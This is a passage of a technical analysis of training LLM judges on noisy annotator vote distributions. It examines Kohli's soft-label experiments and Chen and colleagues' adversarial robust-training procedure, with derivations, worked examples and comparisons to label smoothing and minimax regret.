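Researchers can directly measure how much noisy votes harm a model by training the same model on smaller and larger samples of votes. An early study of this kind, *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017), had labels from 1,000 crowd workers for 180 sentence pairs, and found that soft labels from 20 of them were as good for training as soft labels from all 1,000.

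Kohli did this on a larger scale with ChaosNLI. The model was DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder (a model that reads text and outputs a label but doesn't write) with 86 million parameters. It had already been trained on the sentence-pair task. Kohli split the 3,113 items into 2,179 for training, 467 for validation and 467 for testing. For each training item, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the 100 votes, or used them all, and trained the model to minimize the KL divergence between its predictions and the resulting vote shares. Combining five random starts of the model with five draws of votes gave 25 runs for each number of votes. The test labels were always based on all 100 votes.

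Kohli also measured entropy correlation, the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the human votes. It is high when the model is uncertain about the same items that divide people. The second pair of columns below is from a repeat of the experiment on DICES-990, the content-safety dataset, where the largest sample was 58 votes.

| Training labels | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES-990, KL divergence | DICES-990, entropy correlation |
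|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0.323 | 0.440 |
| 3 votes | 0.154 | 0.569 | 0.082 | 0.645 |
| 5 votes | 0.149 | 0.588 | 0.073 | 0.669 |
| 10 votes | 0.144 | 0.608 | 0.065 | 0.715 |
| 20 votes | 0.140 | 0.633 | 0.061 | 0.736 |
| 50 votes | 0.137 | 0.648 | 0.058 | 0.747 |
| All votes (100 or 58) | 0.135 | 0.652 | 0.054 | 0.771 |

On ChaosNLI, replacing majority labels with soft labels made from three votes cut the divergence by 0.078. Going from five votes to a hundred cut it by only another 0.014. By the rule of thumb above, each five-vote label carries about 0.2 nats of noise, so very little of that noise reached the predictions for new items, apparently because the model averaged most of it out.

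Models trained on three-vote labels were also better at identifying divisive items than the labels themselves. The entropy of a three-vote label has a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes, whereas the models reached a correlation of 0.569 on unseen items.

Entropy correlation improves more slowly than divergence with extra votes. Five votes gave 85% of the total improvement in divergence over majority labels, but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation, which needed 20 to 50 votes to level off. Kohli's explanation is that divergence depends mostly on the probability of the largest category, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller categories. Extra votes would therefore be more useful for identifying items that need human review than the divergence suggests.

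Kohli found the same pattern with a larger encoder, RoBERTa-large, where going from five votes to a hundred reduced the divergence by 0.018 nats. On DICES-990, going from five votes to 58 reduced it by 0.019 nats. That reduction is small compared with the improvement over majority labels, but the divergence was about a third higher with five votes than with 58. Kohli calls the DICES result exploratory because the dataset differs from ChaosNLI in several ways, including its size and number of categories.

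### Why LLM evaluators may differ

If these results carried over to LLM evaluators, a method that did nothing but undo sampling noise could gain only about 0.014 nats on items with five votes. A method that also regularized the model in other ways might gain more, since training on 100 votes doesn't give a perfect model either. But the figure may not carry over, for several reasons.

Kohli kept the version of each model that did best on validation items with all 100 votes. This would tend to discard the later epochs, when memorization does the most damage. A developer with five votes per item could also stop early. By the noise identity, five-vote validation labels would still favor the right version on average, but the choice would be less reliable than with 100 votes.

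The effect of model size is less clear. Chen and colleagues' judges have seven or eight billion parameters, roughly 90 times as many as Kohli's main model, which gives them far more capacity to memorize. But a larger model may also start with more knowledge of the task and so have less need to memorize. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 16% of the preference labels halved the gap in score between better and worse responses for a DeBERTa reward model, while it took 33% to do the same for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. That hints that the larger model is more robust, but the two differ in more than size, and a well-calibrated model should give smaller gaps when its labels are less reliable. The fine-tuning method also matters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, was less affected by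 label noise than training the whole model.

The LLM judges probably benefit from having more training data, which lets them average over more items. Chen and colleagues had about 8,000 training items for each sentence-pair dataset and about 4,000 for SummEval, while Kohli had 2,179.

Their votes may be worse, however. Kohli drew the training votes at random from the same people whose votes made up the test labels, so the experiment includes sampling noise but no differences between annotator pools and no duplicated ratings. Summary ratings also use five categories instead of two or three, which by the rule of thumb doubles the noise term compared with three. Kohli did not test fewer than three votes, while MT-Bench, the dataset of chatbot comparisons that Chen and colleagues used, guarantees only one vote per comparison. With a single vote, the soft label and the majority label are identical.

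## How the adversarial training procedure works

Chen and colleagues change ordinary soft-label training in two ways. They mix some of the majority label into the loss, and they replace each item's vote shares with a nearby distribution that the judge currently fits worse. Mixing in the majority label always makes the training target more certain, while the replacement can make it more or less certain, depending on the judge's current prediction. The replacement probably has no effect on many items.

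### The mixed loss

Take one item with vote shares $p$, prediction $q$ and majority label $r$, written as a distribution with 1 for the winning category and 0 elsewhere. Before any adversary comes in, the loss is

$$\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) + (1-\alpha)\Big(-\sum_i r_i \ln q_i\Big).$$

The second part is the cross-entropy against the majority label. With $\alpha = 1$, training uses only soft labels, and with $\alpha = 0$, it is the usual training on majority labels. Chen and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 0.8$.

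To see which prediction minimizes the loss, suppose the judge could predict anything at all for this item. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms that contain $q$ gives

$$\alpha \sum_i p_i \ln p_i - \sum_i \big(\alpha p_i + (1-\alpha) r_i\big) \ln q_i.$$

The first sum doesn't depend on $q$. The rest is the cross-entropy between $q$ and a mixture of the votes and the majority label, and a cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target. The best prediction is therefore

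$$q = \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r.$$

For votes of $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, a judge that minimized the loss perfectly would predict $(0.68, 0.32)$, which has a KL divergence of 0.014 nats from the votes.

This is an odd choice for small samples, which already look more unanimous than the population, but it does little harm if the judge averages over many similar items. With five votes per item and ties settled by a coin flip, the average target gives the leading category 0.83 when $p^* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and 0.52 when $p^* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The published definition of $r$ has no rule for ties. If five people vote 2–2–1, the target is either $(0.52, 0.32, 0.16)$ or $(0.32, 0.52, 0.16)$, even though the top two categories have the same number of votes.

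Chen and colleagues justify the mixture by saying that it stabilizes training. They compare it to knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from both the full output distribution of a "teacher" model and the true labels. They argue that the soft targets carry more information and the hard labels give more direct guidance, which helps training converge. As evidence, they report that the judge's final divergence from the votes increased when they raised $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1.

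That result suggests that the mixture helped, but it doesn't show that training was unstable without it. Loss curves or the spread across repeated runs would be better evidence. The comparison with distillation is also inexact, because a true label can correct a teacher's mistake, whereas $r$ is computed from $p$ and adds no information. Without the adversary, the mixed loss has the same gradient as soft-label training on the target $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$, so any extra stability would have to come from the more confident target. The majority label is more clearly useful once the adversary changes the targets, because $r$ stays fixed.

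### The worst-case objective

The adversarial version replaces $p$ with the worst distribution $p'$ in the perturbation set $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_x \; \max_{p' \in \mathcal{E}(x)} \Big[\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \parallel q_\theta(x)) + (1-\alpha)\Big(-\sum_i r_i \ln q_{\theta,i}(x)\Big)\Big].$$

Each item has its own $p'$. Only the divergence depends on $p'$, so the adversary chooses $p'$ to maximize it. The label $r$ is still the majority of the original votes, even if a different label is most probable under $p'$.

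A distribution belongs to $\mathcal{E}$ if its straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance from the votes is no more than the radius $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{E} = \Big\{p' : p'_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i p'_i = 1,\; \lVert p' - p \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\Big\}.$$

With two categories, moving a share $t$ from one to the other moves the distribution a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,t$, so a radius of 0.25 allows a shift of up to about 0.177. For votes of $(0.6, 0.4)$, the set runs from $(0.42, 0.58)$ to $(0.78, 0.22)$.

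The worst case is guaranteed to limit the judge's divergence from $p^*$ only if the set contains $p^*$, and often it doesn't. With five votes and a radius of 0.25, the set contains $p^*$ in 84% of samples from $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ but only 49% of samples from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. With a single vote from the second population, the set never contains $p^*$. Chen and colleagues use the same radius for every item, though the typical distance between $p$ and $p^*$ shrinks as the number of votes increases. A radius that depended on the number of votes would fit their reasoning better.

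### Searching for the worst target

To look for the worst $p'$, Chen and colleagues use projected gradient descent, run uphill because the aim is to raise the divergence. The search starts at the votes, with $p' = p$. The gradient of the divergence with respect to each share is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p'_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \parallel q) = \ln\frac{p'_i}{q_i} + 1.$$

The gradient is largest for the category with the highest ratio of share to judge's probability. Each step adds the gradient, multiplied by a step size $\eta$, to the current shares.

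The result of the gradient step usually doesn't add up to 1 and may lie too far from $p$, so the projection replaces it with the closest distribution in $\mathcal{E}$. As long as no share would become negative and the radius isn't exceeded, the projection subtracts the same amount from every share. The "+1" in the gradient therefore cancels out, and only the differences between the log-ratios affect the update. When either condition fails, finding the closest point is a small convex optimization problem that a standard solver such as CVXPY can handle.

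*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) describes the standard search for images, which starts at a random point in the allowed set. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so its length doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. Chen and colleagues instead start their search at the votes themselves and use the full gradient, so their steps are short when the judge nearly matches the votes.

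The search also takes much less compute than an attack on an image, where each step changes the prediction and so requires another run of the network. Changing the votes does not affect $q$, so one pass through the language model is enough for the entire inner loop. Beyond that pass, the loop needs only five small projections per item, or about 80,000 in total for 8,000 training items and two epochs.

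### The model update and the settings

Once the search ends, $p'$ stays fixed and the judge's parameters change to reduce the mixed loss. The gradient with respect to the judge's logits is

$$q - \big(\alpha p' + (1-\alpha) r\big),$$

so the update pushes the prediction toward a mixture of the altered votes and the original majority label. The prompts tell the judge to answer with a label or a score and give no reasons, which means that $q$ can be read from the start of its answer. In pseudocode, with the final settings:

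```
for epoch in 1, 2:
    for each batch:
        for each item (x, p) in the batch:
            q = judge's probabilities for the allowed answers to x
            r = majority label of p
            target = p
            repeat 5 times:
                gradient = log(target / q) + 1
                y = target + 0.05 * gradient
                target = closest distribution to y within 0.25 of p
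            item_loss = 0.8 * KL(target || q) + 0.2 * cross_entropy(r, q)
        update the judge to reduce the mean item_loss,
            treating every target as a constant
```

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B this way. They used the same optimizer settings throughout and searched over the weight $\alpha$ and the radius.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
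| Optimizer and learning rate | AdamW, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Epochs | 2 |
| Inner steps and step size | 5 steps, $\eta = 0.05$ |
| Radii tried | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
| Weights $\alpha$ tried | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| Chosen values | $\varepsilon = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.8$ |
| Data split | 80% training, 20% test |

A radius of 0 turns off the adversary. The chosen radius is the largest one they tried. They describe no separate validation set, so they may well have chosen both values based on results on the test items.

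Lyu and colleagues later rebuilt the method as a comparison for their own. They found no released code, so they worked from the written description, using the same $\alpha$, radius and inner steps. They fine-tuned with LoRA, choosing rank-16 adapters on the attention layers because the original paper doesn't specify the adapters. The original likely used a similar way to save memory, since it ran on one GPU with 40 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning with AdamW stores four numbers for each parameter (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), which takes 56 gigabytes for seven billion parameters even at two bytes per number.

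These equations and settings appear in the May 2025 preprint, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*. The version in the NeurIPS proceedings is 30 pages long instead of 19, and its abstract describes the same three components: the KL divergence, the auxiliary cross-entropy and the adversary. That abstract adds the aim of matching the true distribution. In the preprint's abstract, Chen and colleagues presented the adversary as protection against "distribution perturbations". They described the judge's accuracy as improved in that abstract, but as "competitive" in the proceedings.

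### One inner loop by hand

Suppose the votes are $p = (0.6, 0.4)$ and the judge predicts $q = (0.8, 0.2)$. The first gradient is

$$\Big(\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 1,\; \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} + 1\Big) \approx (0.71, 1.69).$$

Multiplying by 0.05 and adding the result to the votes gives $(0.636, 0.485)$, which sums to 1.120. The projection takes 0.060 from each share, and the new target is about $(0.575, 0.425)$. Repeating this four more times gives:

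| Steps taken | Target $p'$ | Gradient there | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \parallel q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.71, 1.69) | 0.105 |
| 1 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.67, 1.75) | 0.130 |
| 2 | (0.548, 0.452) | (0.62, 1.81) | 0.161 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.57, 1.88) | 0.198 |
| 4 | (0.486, 0.514) | (0.50, 1.94) | 0.243 |
| 5 | (0.450, 0.550) | not needed | 0.298 |

The divergence has nearly tripled, and the altered votes now favor the second category. The steps get longer because the gap between the target and the prediction keeps widening.

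The search hasn't found the worst case, however. The final target is 0.21 from the votes, but the set extends to 0.25, where the divergence would be 0.34. Any radius above 0.21 would have given the same target for this item, while a radius of 0.20 would have stopped the target at $(0.459, 0.541)$. Because the search takes only five short steps, the two largest radii tried are hard to tell apart on items like this one.

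The majority label now limits the adversary's effect. The update uses $0.8 \times (0.450, 0.550) + 0.2 \times (1, 0)$, which is $(0.56, 0.44)$, so the judge still trains toward a majority for the first category. Its prediction of 0.80 is 0.24 above that target, compared with 0.20 above the plain vote share and 0.12 above the mixed target without the adversary. For an overconfident judge, the adversary more than offsets the tilt toward the majority.

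### Away from the judge's prediction

The target moved toward an even split because the judge's prediction was more lopsided than the vote. A prediction less lopsided than the vote would have moved the target the other way. For the same votes and a prediction of $(0.5, 0.5)$, five steps take the target to $(0.66, 0.34)$ and raise the divergence from 0.020 to 0.054. Mixing in the majority label then gives $(0.73, 0.27)$, so the response that won three of the five votes has a target of 73%.

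In both cases the adversary enlarges the existing mismatch. It has no information about $p^*$ and does not estimate how another five people would vote. Consider the earlier example with votes of $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ for A, tie and B, a prediction of $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and a population that divides $(0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$. The adversary pushes in a helpful direction here by chance, because both the judge and the five voters underrate B. Five steps give a target of $(0.50, 0.12, 0.39)$. The share for A is now almost exactly right, but the share for B is too high, and the tie has fallen to 0.12 although the judge, the voters and the population all put it at 0.2. The population's divergence from this target is 0.036, slightly more than the 0.030 for the original votes.

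The procedure therefore differs from label smoothing, which always makes targets less certain. The two may look alike at the start of fine-tuning, because untrained judges tend to be overconfident. They behave differently once the judge becomes less certain than a particular set of votes, as a good judge often should be when five people happen to agree more than the population does.

The sharpening occurs because the inner search uses KL divergence. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), an earlier method that alters both images and their labels, uses cross-entropy, whose gradient for category $i$ is $-\ln q_i$. This favors the categories to which the model assigns the lowest probability, whatever the current label. With a prediction of $(0.5, 0.5)$, all the gradients are equal and the label doesn't move. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, so an adversary can also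 raise it by making the target more certain.

If the judge's prediction $q$ exactly matches the vote shares $p$, and every category has at least one vote, the gradient is 1 for every category. The projection cancels it, so the target never leaves $p$. For votes of $(0.6, 0.4)$, the worst member of the full set has a divergence of 0.07 from such a prediction, but the search doesn't find it because it starts at $p$, where the projected gradient is zero. A random start would avoid this. As published, the procedure is supposed to prevent overfitting to the vote shares, but it exerts no adversarial pressure on a judge that has memorized them perfectly and only pulls it toward the majority label.

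When the gap between target and prediction is small, the adversary has much the same effect as increasing the weight on the votes. With two categories, each step multiplies the gap by about $1 + 0.025/(q_1 q_2)$. For predictions near $(0.6, 0.4)$, this factor is about 1.10, or about 1.64 over five steps. The update then pushes the judge toward the votes about 1.64 times as hard, while the push toward the majority label stays the same. The ratio of the two weights rises from 0.8 : 0.2 to about 1.31 : 0.2, the same as raising $\alpha$ from 0.8 to about 0.87.

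If the judge trained on this item alone, it would settle at about $(0.65, 0.35)$ instead of $(0.68, 0.32)$. This isn't the exact solution of the min–max problem, which assumes a perfect inner search. Adding the adversary at the same nominal $\alpha$ therefore also changes the effective weight, which could account for part of any improvement.

### Unanimous votes

Chen and colleagues don't discuss categories that received no votes, but their formulas imply that the target share of such a category stays at zero. (This derivation is not theirs.) Suppose all five people choose the first of two categories, so $p = (1, 0)$. The gradient for the second category is $\ln(0/q_2) + 1$, which is minus infinity. A step in that direction makes the second share hugely negative, and the projection returns it to zero. The target is therefore still $(1, 0)$ after one step or five.

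For some predictions this is the right answer. If the judge predicts $(0.8, 0.2)$, its divergence from the unanimous vote is 0.22, and every other distribution within 0.25 of the vote has a lower divergence, so the vote itself is the worst case. But if the judge gives the winner more than about 93%, the worst case is at the other end of the set. For a prediction of $(0.99, 0.01)$, the divergence is 0.01 at the unanimous vote and 0.36 at $(0.82, 0.18)$. A full search would find that softer target and train the judge to be less certain. Following the gradient doesn't reach it, because the divergence falls before it rises as the target moves away from the vote.

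When the vote is unanimous, $r$ equals $p$, so both parts of the loss reduce to $-\ln q_1$ and the method becomes ordinary training on the majority label. This is common. Most of the validated pairs in SNLI and MNLI are unanimous. In SummEval, Lyu and colleagues found that about 85% of the expert ratings for consistency and fluency were fives. Three experts rated each summary, so at least 55% of the summaries must have received three fives on each of those criteria. *Beyond correlation* (2024) notes that the number of raters varies in MT-Bench, and every comparison there with a single vote is also unanimous.

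The problem is milder when votes are only partly divided. If five people vote 4–1–0, the adversary can move probability between the first two categories, but the third stays at zero. Samples this small often miss a category by chance, and the adversary can never restore it.

All this assumes that the program follows the published equations exactly, which nobody outside the project can check because no code is available. Programs often treat zeros specially to avoid infinite values, and the result would depend on the details. Replacing the infinite gradient with zero, however, changes nothing for a unanimous vote, because the winner's gradient is still positive and the projection returns the target to $(1, 0)$.

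Adding a small constant to the empty category works only if the constant is larger than the judge's probability for that category. Otherwise the adversary, which moves targets away from predictions, pushes the category's share back to zero. With a constant of 0.01 and a prediction of $(0.999, 0.001)$, three steps move the target to the edge of the set at $(0.82, 0.18)$. The target doesn't move if the constant is $10^{-8}$, which a programmer might add to keep the logarithm finite.

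*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020), which trains classifiers against changes in how common each class is, points out that updates based on KL divergence become unstable near the edge of the set of distributions. It adds a constant to keep the adversary's distribution away from the corners. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* avoids this problem because its cross-entropy gradient contains only the model's probabilities and not the label's. For a label of $(1, 0, 0)$ and a prediction of $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, one step of size 0.05 along that gradient gives an adversarial label of about $(0.93, 0.035, 0.035)$. The two losing categories get equal shares because the model rates them equally, and in that case the result is the same as ordinary label smoothing.

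## What the worst-case objective asks the model to predict

The published procedure searches for the worst target in five short steps and often stops before reaching it, so a judge trained this way doesn't show what the objective itself rewards. Chen and colleagues don't work out the exact solution, which would give different predictions, some of them more confident than the votes. The numerical results below are original calculations unless a named work is cited as the source.

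### The guarantee behind robust training

Distributionally robust optimization means choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of plausible distributions:

$$\min_x \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x, Z)].$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain outcome and $\ell$ the loss. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Much later, researchers began to use sets that contain every distribution within some radius of the observed data. Chen and colleagues use such a set for each item. The decision is the prediction $q$, and the outcome is one annotator's vote.

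The statistical argument for this is short. A maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member, so if $\mathcal{E}$ contains $p^*$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \parallel q) \le \max_{p' \in \mathcal{E}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \parallel q)$$

for every prediction $q$. Kuhn and colleagues give the general version. If the set contains the true distribution with probability at least $1 - \eta$, then with at least that probability the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true loss of every decision at once. That includes the decision that training ends up choosing, for which an ordinary training loss tends to be too optimistic.

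However, the inequality only bounds the loss from above, so it doesn't show that the prediction with the best worst case is closer to $p^*$ than the vote shares are. The bound is also guaranteed only for the true maximum, because a search that stops early returns a value that is too low and may be less than the actual loss.

### The exact solution for one item

If an item has two categories, the majority-label term is left out and the radius is 0.25, the set contains every distribution in which the leading category's share is between a lower end $a$ and an upper end $b$. For votes of $(0.8, 0.2)$, these are 0.623 and 0.977. The KL divergence is a convex function of the target, so its maximum is at one of the two ends.

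Raising the predicted share $q$ of the leading category brings it closer to the upper end and takes it further from the lower end. The larger of the two divergences is therefore smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal and solving for $q$ gives

$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{H(a) - H(b)}{b - a},$$

where $H(a)$ is the entropy of $(a, 1-a)$. If the adversary maximizes cross-entropy instead, the best prediction is the member of the set with the highest entropy, which is the one closest to an even split.

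| Votes | Shares the set allows for the leading category | Best prediction, KL adversary | Best prediction, cross-entropy adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.823 to 1 | 0.933 | 0.823 |
| 4–1 | 0.623 to 0.977 | 0.827 | 0.623 |
| 3–2 | 0.423 to 0.777 | 0.605 | 0.500 |

The KL adversary softens the prediction for the unanimous vote, but it makes the prediction for the 4–1 vote slightly more confident than the vote itself. A prediction of 0.8 has a divergence of 0.083 from the lower end and 0.145 from the upper end. At 0.827, both divergences are 0.116.

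The two sides differ because KL divergence is more sensitive to errors about near-certain distributions. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) describes this through the curvature of the function that generates each loss. For KL divergence the curvature is $1/(p(1-p))$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. For squared error the curvature is constant, so the best prediction would be the midpoint of the set. That midpoint is 0.912 for the unanimous vote and exactly 0.8 for the 4–1 vote, so a squared-error adversary would have no effect on the 4–1 item.

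Adding the majority-label term back at its published weight of 0.2 wouldn't change any of the three KL solutions, because the worst-case divergence has a sharp corner at its minimum and the extra term is too weak to shift the prediction away from it.

### Why the two losses part

Cross-entropy and KL divergence are interchangeable only while the target is fixed. Cross-entropy includes the target's own entropy, so an adversary can increase it by finding a population with divided preferences, even if the judge predicts that population perfectly. KL divergence subtracts this entropy, leaving only the loss that a better prediction would have avoided, which decision theorists call the regret.

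Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that under very general conditions, the prediction with the smallest worst-case cross-entropy over a closed, convex set of distributions is the set's maximum-entropy member. For the 4–1 item, that member is the lower end of the set, 0.623. Predicting 0.623 gives a cross-entropy of 0.662 against the lower end, and any other prediction does worse there. The loss from predicting 0.623 is lower against every other member of the set, so no other prediction has a better worst case.

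The drawback is visible in the 3–2 item, whose set includes an even split, so the best worst-case prediction is 50–50 whichever category won. Che and colleagues warn of the same problem in a related setting, where someone learns from data of unknown quality. A learner who guards against the lowest possible payoff ignores the data, because in the worst case they are worthless. A regret objective also penalizes the learner for ignoring data that could have been informative.

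*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example of how noise can distort the choice of estimate when minimizing worst-case loss. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean must be estimated as either 0.3 or 0.6, under squared error. The estimate 0.3 has losses of 0.04 and 0.29 on the two distributions, while 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore selects 0.6, although most of the loss on the noisy distribution is unavoidable. Compared with the better candidate on each distribution, the worst excess loss is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6.

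Regret isn't always the better criterion. Agarwal and Zhang also describe a case where minimizing worst-case regret selects a model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions over one with losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. A third model has zero loss on the first distribution, so both of the others have high regret there, and their large difference on the second doesn't affect the choice. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) found that, in a newsvendor example, minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss reduced worst-case regret by much more than it reduced worst-case profit.

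Grünwald and Dawid prove a version of the redundancy-capacity theorem for KL divergence. The adversary's best strategy is usually to draw its target at random from a few distributions, all equally far from the prediction, and the best prediction is their weighted average. For the 4–1 item, the adversary would draw the upper end 58% of the time and the lower end 42%. The worst-case divergence, 0.116 nats, equals the average information that a single vote would give about which end the adversary had drawn.

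Che and colleagues found the same pattern with squared error. Their learner gets one signal about a yes-or-no question and doesn't know how reliable the signal is. The worst source is perfectly informative half the time and worthless the other half, and the learner's best response to a "yes" signal is to assign a probability of 0.75 to "yes".

Training with an exact search would use one target at a time, chosen based on the current prediction rather than at random. The search would return the upper end when the prediction for the 4–1 item was below 0.827 and the lower end when it was above. With small updates, the prediction would hover around 0.827, and the two targets would come up in roughly the proportions given above.

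Which adversary brings a judge closer to the population depends on how divided that population is. Suppose a judge could fit each item separately and used one of the two rules in the table above on five votes. Averaging over all the votes that could turn up gives these divergences:

| Population share of the leading category | Divergence from the population, KL rule | Divergence from the population, cross-entropy rule |
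|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.144 | 0.027 |
| 0.80 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

Copying the vote shares would give an infinite average in all three rows, because some samples are unanimous when the population isn't. Both rules prevent this. The KL rule works better where most people agree. This is a point in favor of Chen and colleagues' choice, because most validated pairs in SNLI and MNLI got a unanimous vote. The KL rule does much worse on evenly divided items, where a distribution is most useful.

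### Label smoothing as a worst case

The cross-entropy solution for a unanimous vote is a familiar training target. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) starts with ordinary single labels and lets an adversary move up to a share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the labeled category. It measures distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Under cross-entropy loss, the move that increases the loss most is to shift the full share $\alpha$ to the category with the smallest logit. Finding this category needs no iterative search and adds almost nothing to training time.

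Goibert and Dohmatob show that training on these worst-case labels is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty,

$$\alpha\,(z_{\text{label}} - z_{\text{smallest}}),$$

where $z$ stands for the logits. The penalty grows as the model becomes more confident. Standard label smoothing has a similar form, but it spreads $\alpha$ equally over the other categories. A third version of theirs uses a temperature setting to move gradually between the two.

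This result, combined with Grünwald and Dawid's theorem, shows that standard label smoothing is the exact solution to the worst-case problem. The smoothed label has the highest entropy of all distributions that give the labeled category at least $1 - \alpha$, because it divides the remaining probability equally among the other categories (as long as $\alpha$ is small enough that the labeled category still has the highest probability). Goibert and Dohmatob's adversarial labels lead to the same prediction indirectly, by repeatedly raising the probability of whichever category is lowest until all categories except the labeled one are equal.

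For a unanimous vote on a two-category item, training against a cross-entropy adversary with Chen and colleagues' radius is therefore equivalent to label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.177$. With three categories, the equivalent target is about $(0.796, 0.102, 0.102)$. The KL adversary's two-category solution of 0.933 corresponds to much less smoothing, with $\alpha = 0.067$.

Goibert and Dohmatob wanted to protect image classifiers against altered images, not unreliable labels. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later concluded that this protection is incomplete, because attacks with larger steps, restarts or different starting points get through. This finding doesn't affect the mathematics of the labels, but it shows how a weak search can make a model look robust. The same risk exists when the search is for the worst set of votes.

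### Where the published procedure settles

The published search doesn't move when the judge's prediction equals the vote shares $p$ and every category has at least one vote. Without the majority label, the judge's gradient is then also zero, so reproducing the noisy votes is a stationary point of training.

Training generally does not reach the solution of the min–max problem. For the 4–1 item, a prediction of 0.8 has a true worst-case divergence of 0.145, which the exact solution reduces to 0.116. But the search returns a divergence of zero at 0.8, so training does not move the prediction. The gap is larger for a unanimous vote, where training keeps pushing the prediction toward 1 while the exact solution is 0.933.

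Training is also likely to reach this resting point, because near it the adversary mainly strengthens the push toward the votes. For a judge with enough capacity to fit every item separately, the adversary therefore affects how quickly the judge learns the votes more than what it finally predicts. With two categories, trying both ends of the set would fix this with almost no extra computation. With more categories, the search would need several starting points.

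A real judge shares its parameters across thousands of items and usually can't match every vote. The adversary may then still have a regularizing effect. To estimate it, suppose a judge sees many two-category items, each with five votes from a population that divides 80–20, and can't tell the items apart. It has to give them all the same prediction. Training settles where that prediction equals the average target:

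| Training method | Shared prediction |
|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.800 |
| Soft labels with an exact KL adversary | 0.826 |
| Soft labels with the published search | 0.774 |
| Soft labels plus majority label ($\alpha = 0.8$) | 0.828 |
| Soft labels plus majority label, with the published search | 0.797 |

Soft labels alone give the right answer here because the errors in the votes cancel. The exact adversary makes the judge too confident. The published search makes it too uncertain, because the target for a unanimous vote stays at 1 while the targets for 3–2 votes move further down. Adding the majority label to the loss nearly cancels this bias, so the prediction is almost correct.

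That cancellation is partly luck. For a population that divides 90–10, the majority label alone gives 0.918 and adding the published search gives 0.880, which is about as far from the true 0.9 in the other direction. The effects are also small. In the 80–20 case, adding the search to the mixed loss brings the judge only about 0.003 nats closer to the population. Still, the adversary could plausibly help by compensating for the other part of the loss, without finding the worst case or learning anything about sampling noise.

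The search also gives some items more influence on the shared parameters than others. When the gap between votes and prediction is small, the search multiplies the push toward the votes by about 1.6, as found earlier, if the judge predicts 0.6, and by about 3.4 if it predicts 0.9. Training therefore corrects confident predictions more strongly when the votes disagree with them. This could discourage overconfidence, but some votes will disagree only by chance, and the procedure amplifies their influence too.

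*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result for an adversary that reweights whole training examples, within a limit set by a family of measures that includes KL divergence. For models with a single numerical output, any stationary point of training against this adversary is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. If the model is unrestricted and the training distribution is known exactly, robust training can give the same classifier as ordinary training. The paper calls the method "too pessimistic" because people use it to get a classifier that differs from the ordinary one.

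The theorem doesn't apply directly to Chen and colleagues' method, which has a separate set for every item, but a similar result holds for the exact KL solution with two categories. The category with more votes always gets more than half of the predicted probability, so the adversary never changes the verdict. It can still change the probabilities, which are what matter for a judge that has to predict the vote. Hu and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion applies to classification, where developers train with one loss and then count errors. They allow that robust training may work as intended when developers use the same loss for training and evaluation, as with a judge scored on KL divergence, though sensitivity to outliers remains a problem.

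### Choosing the radius

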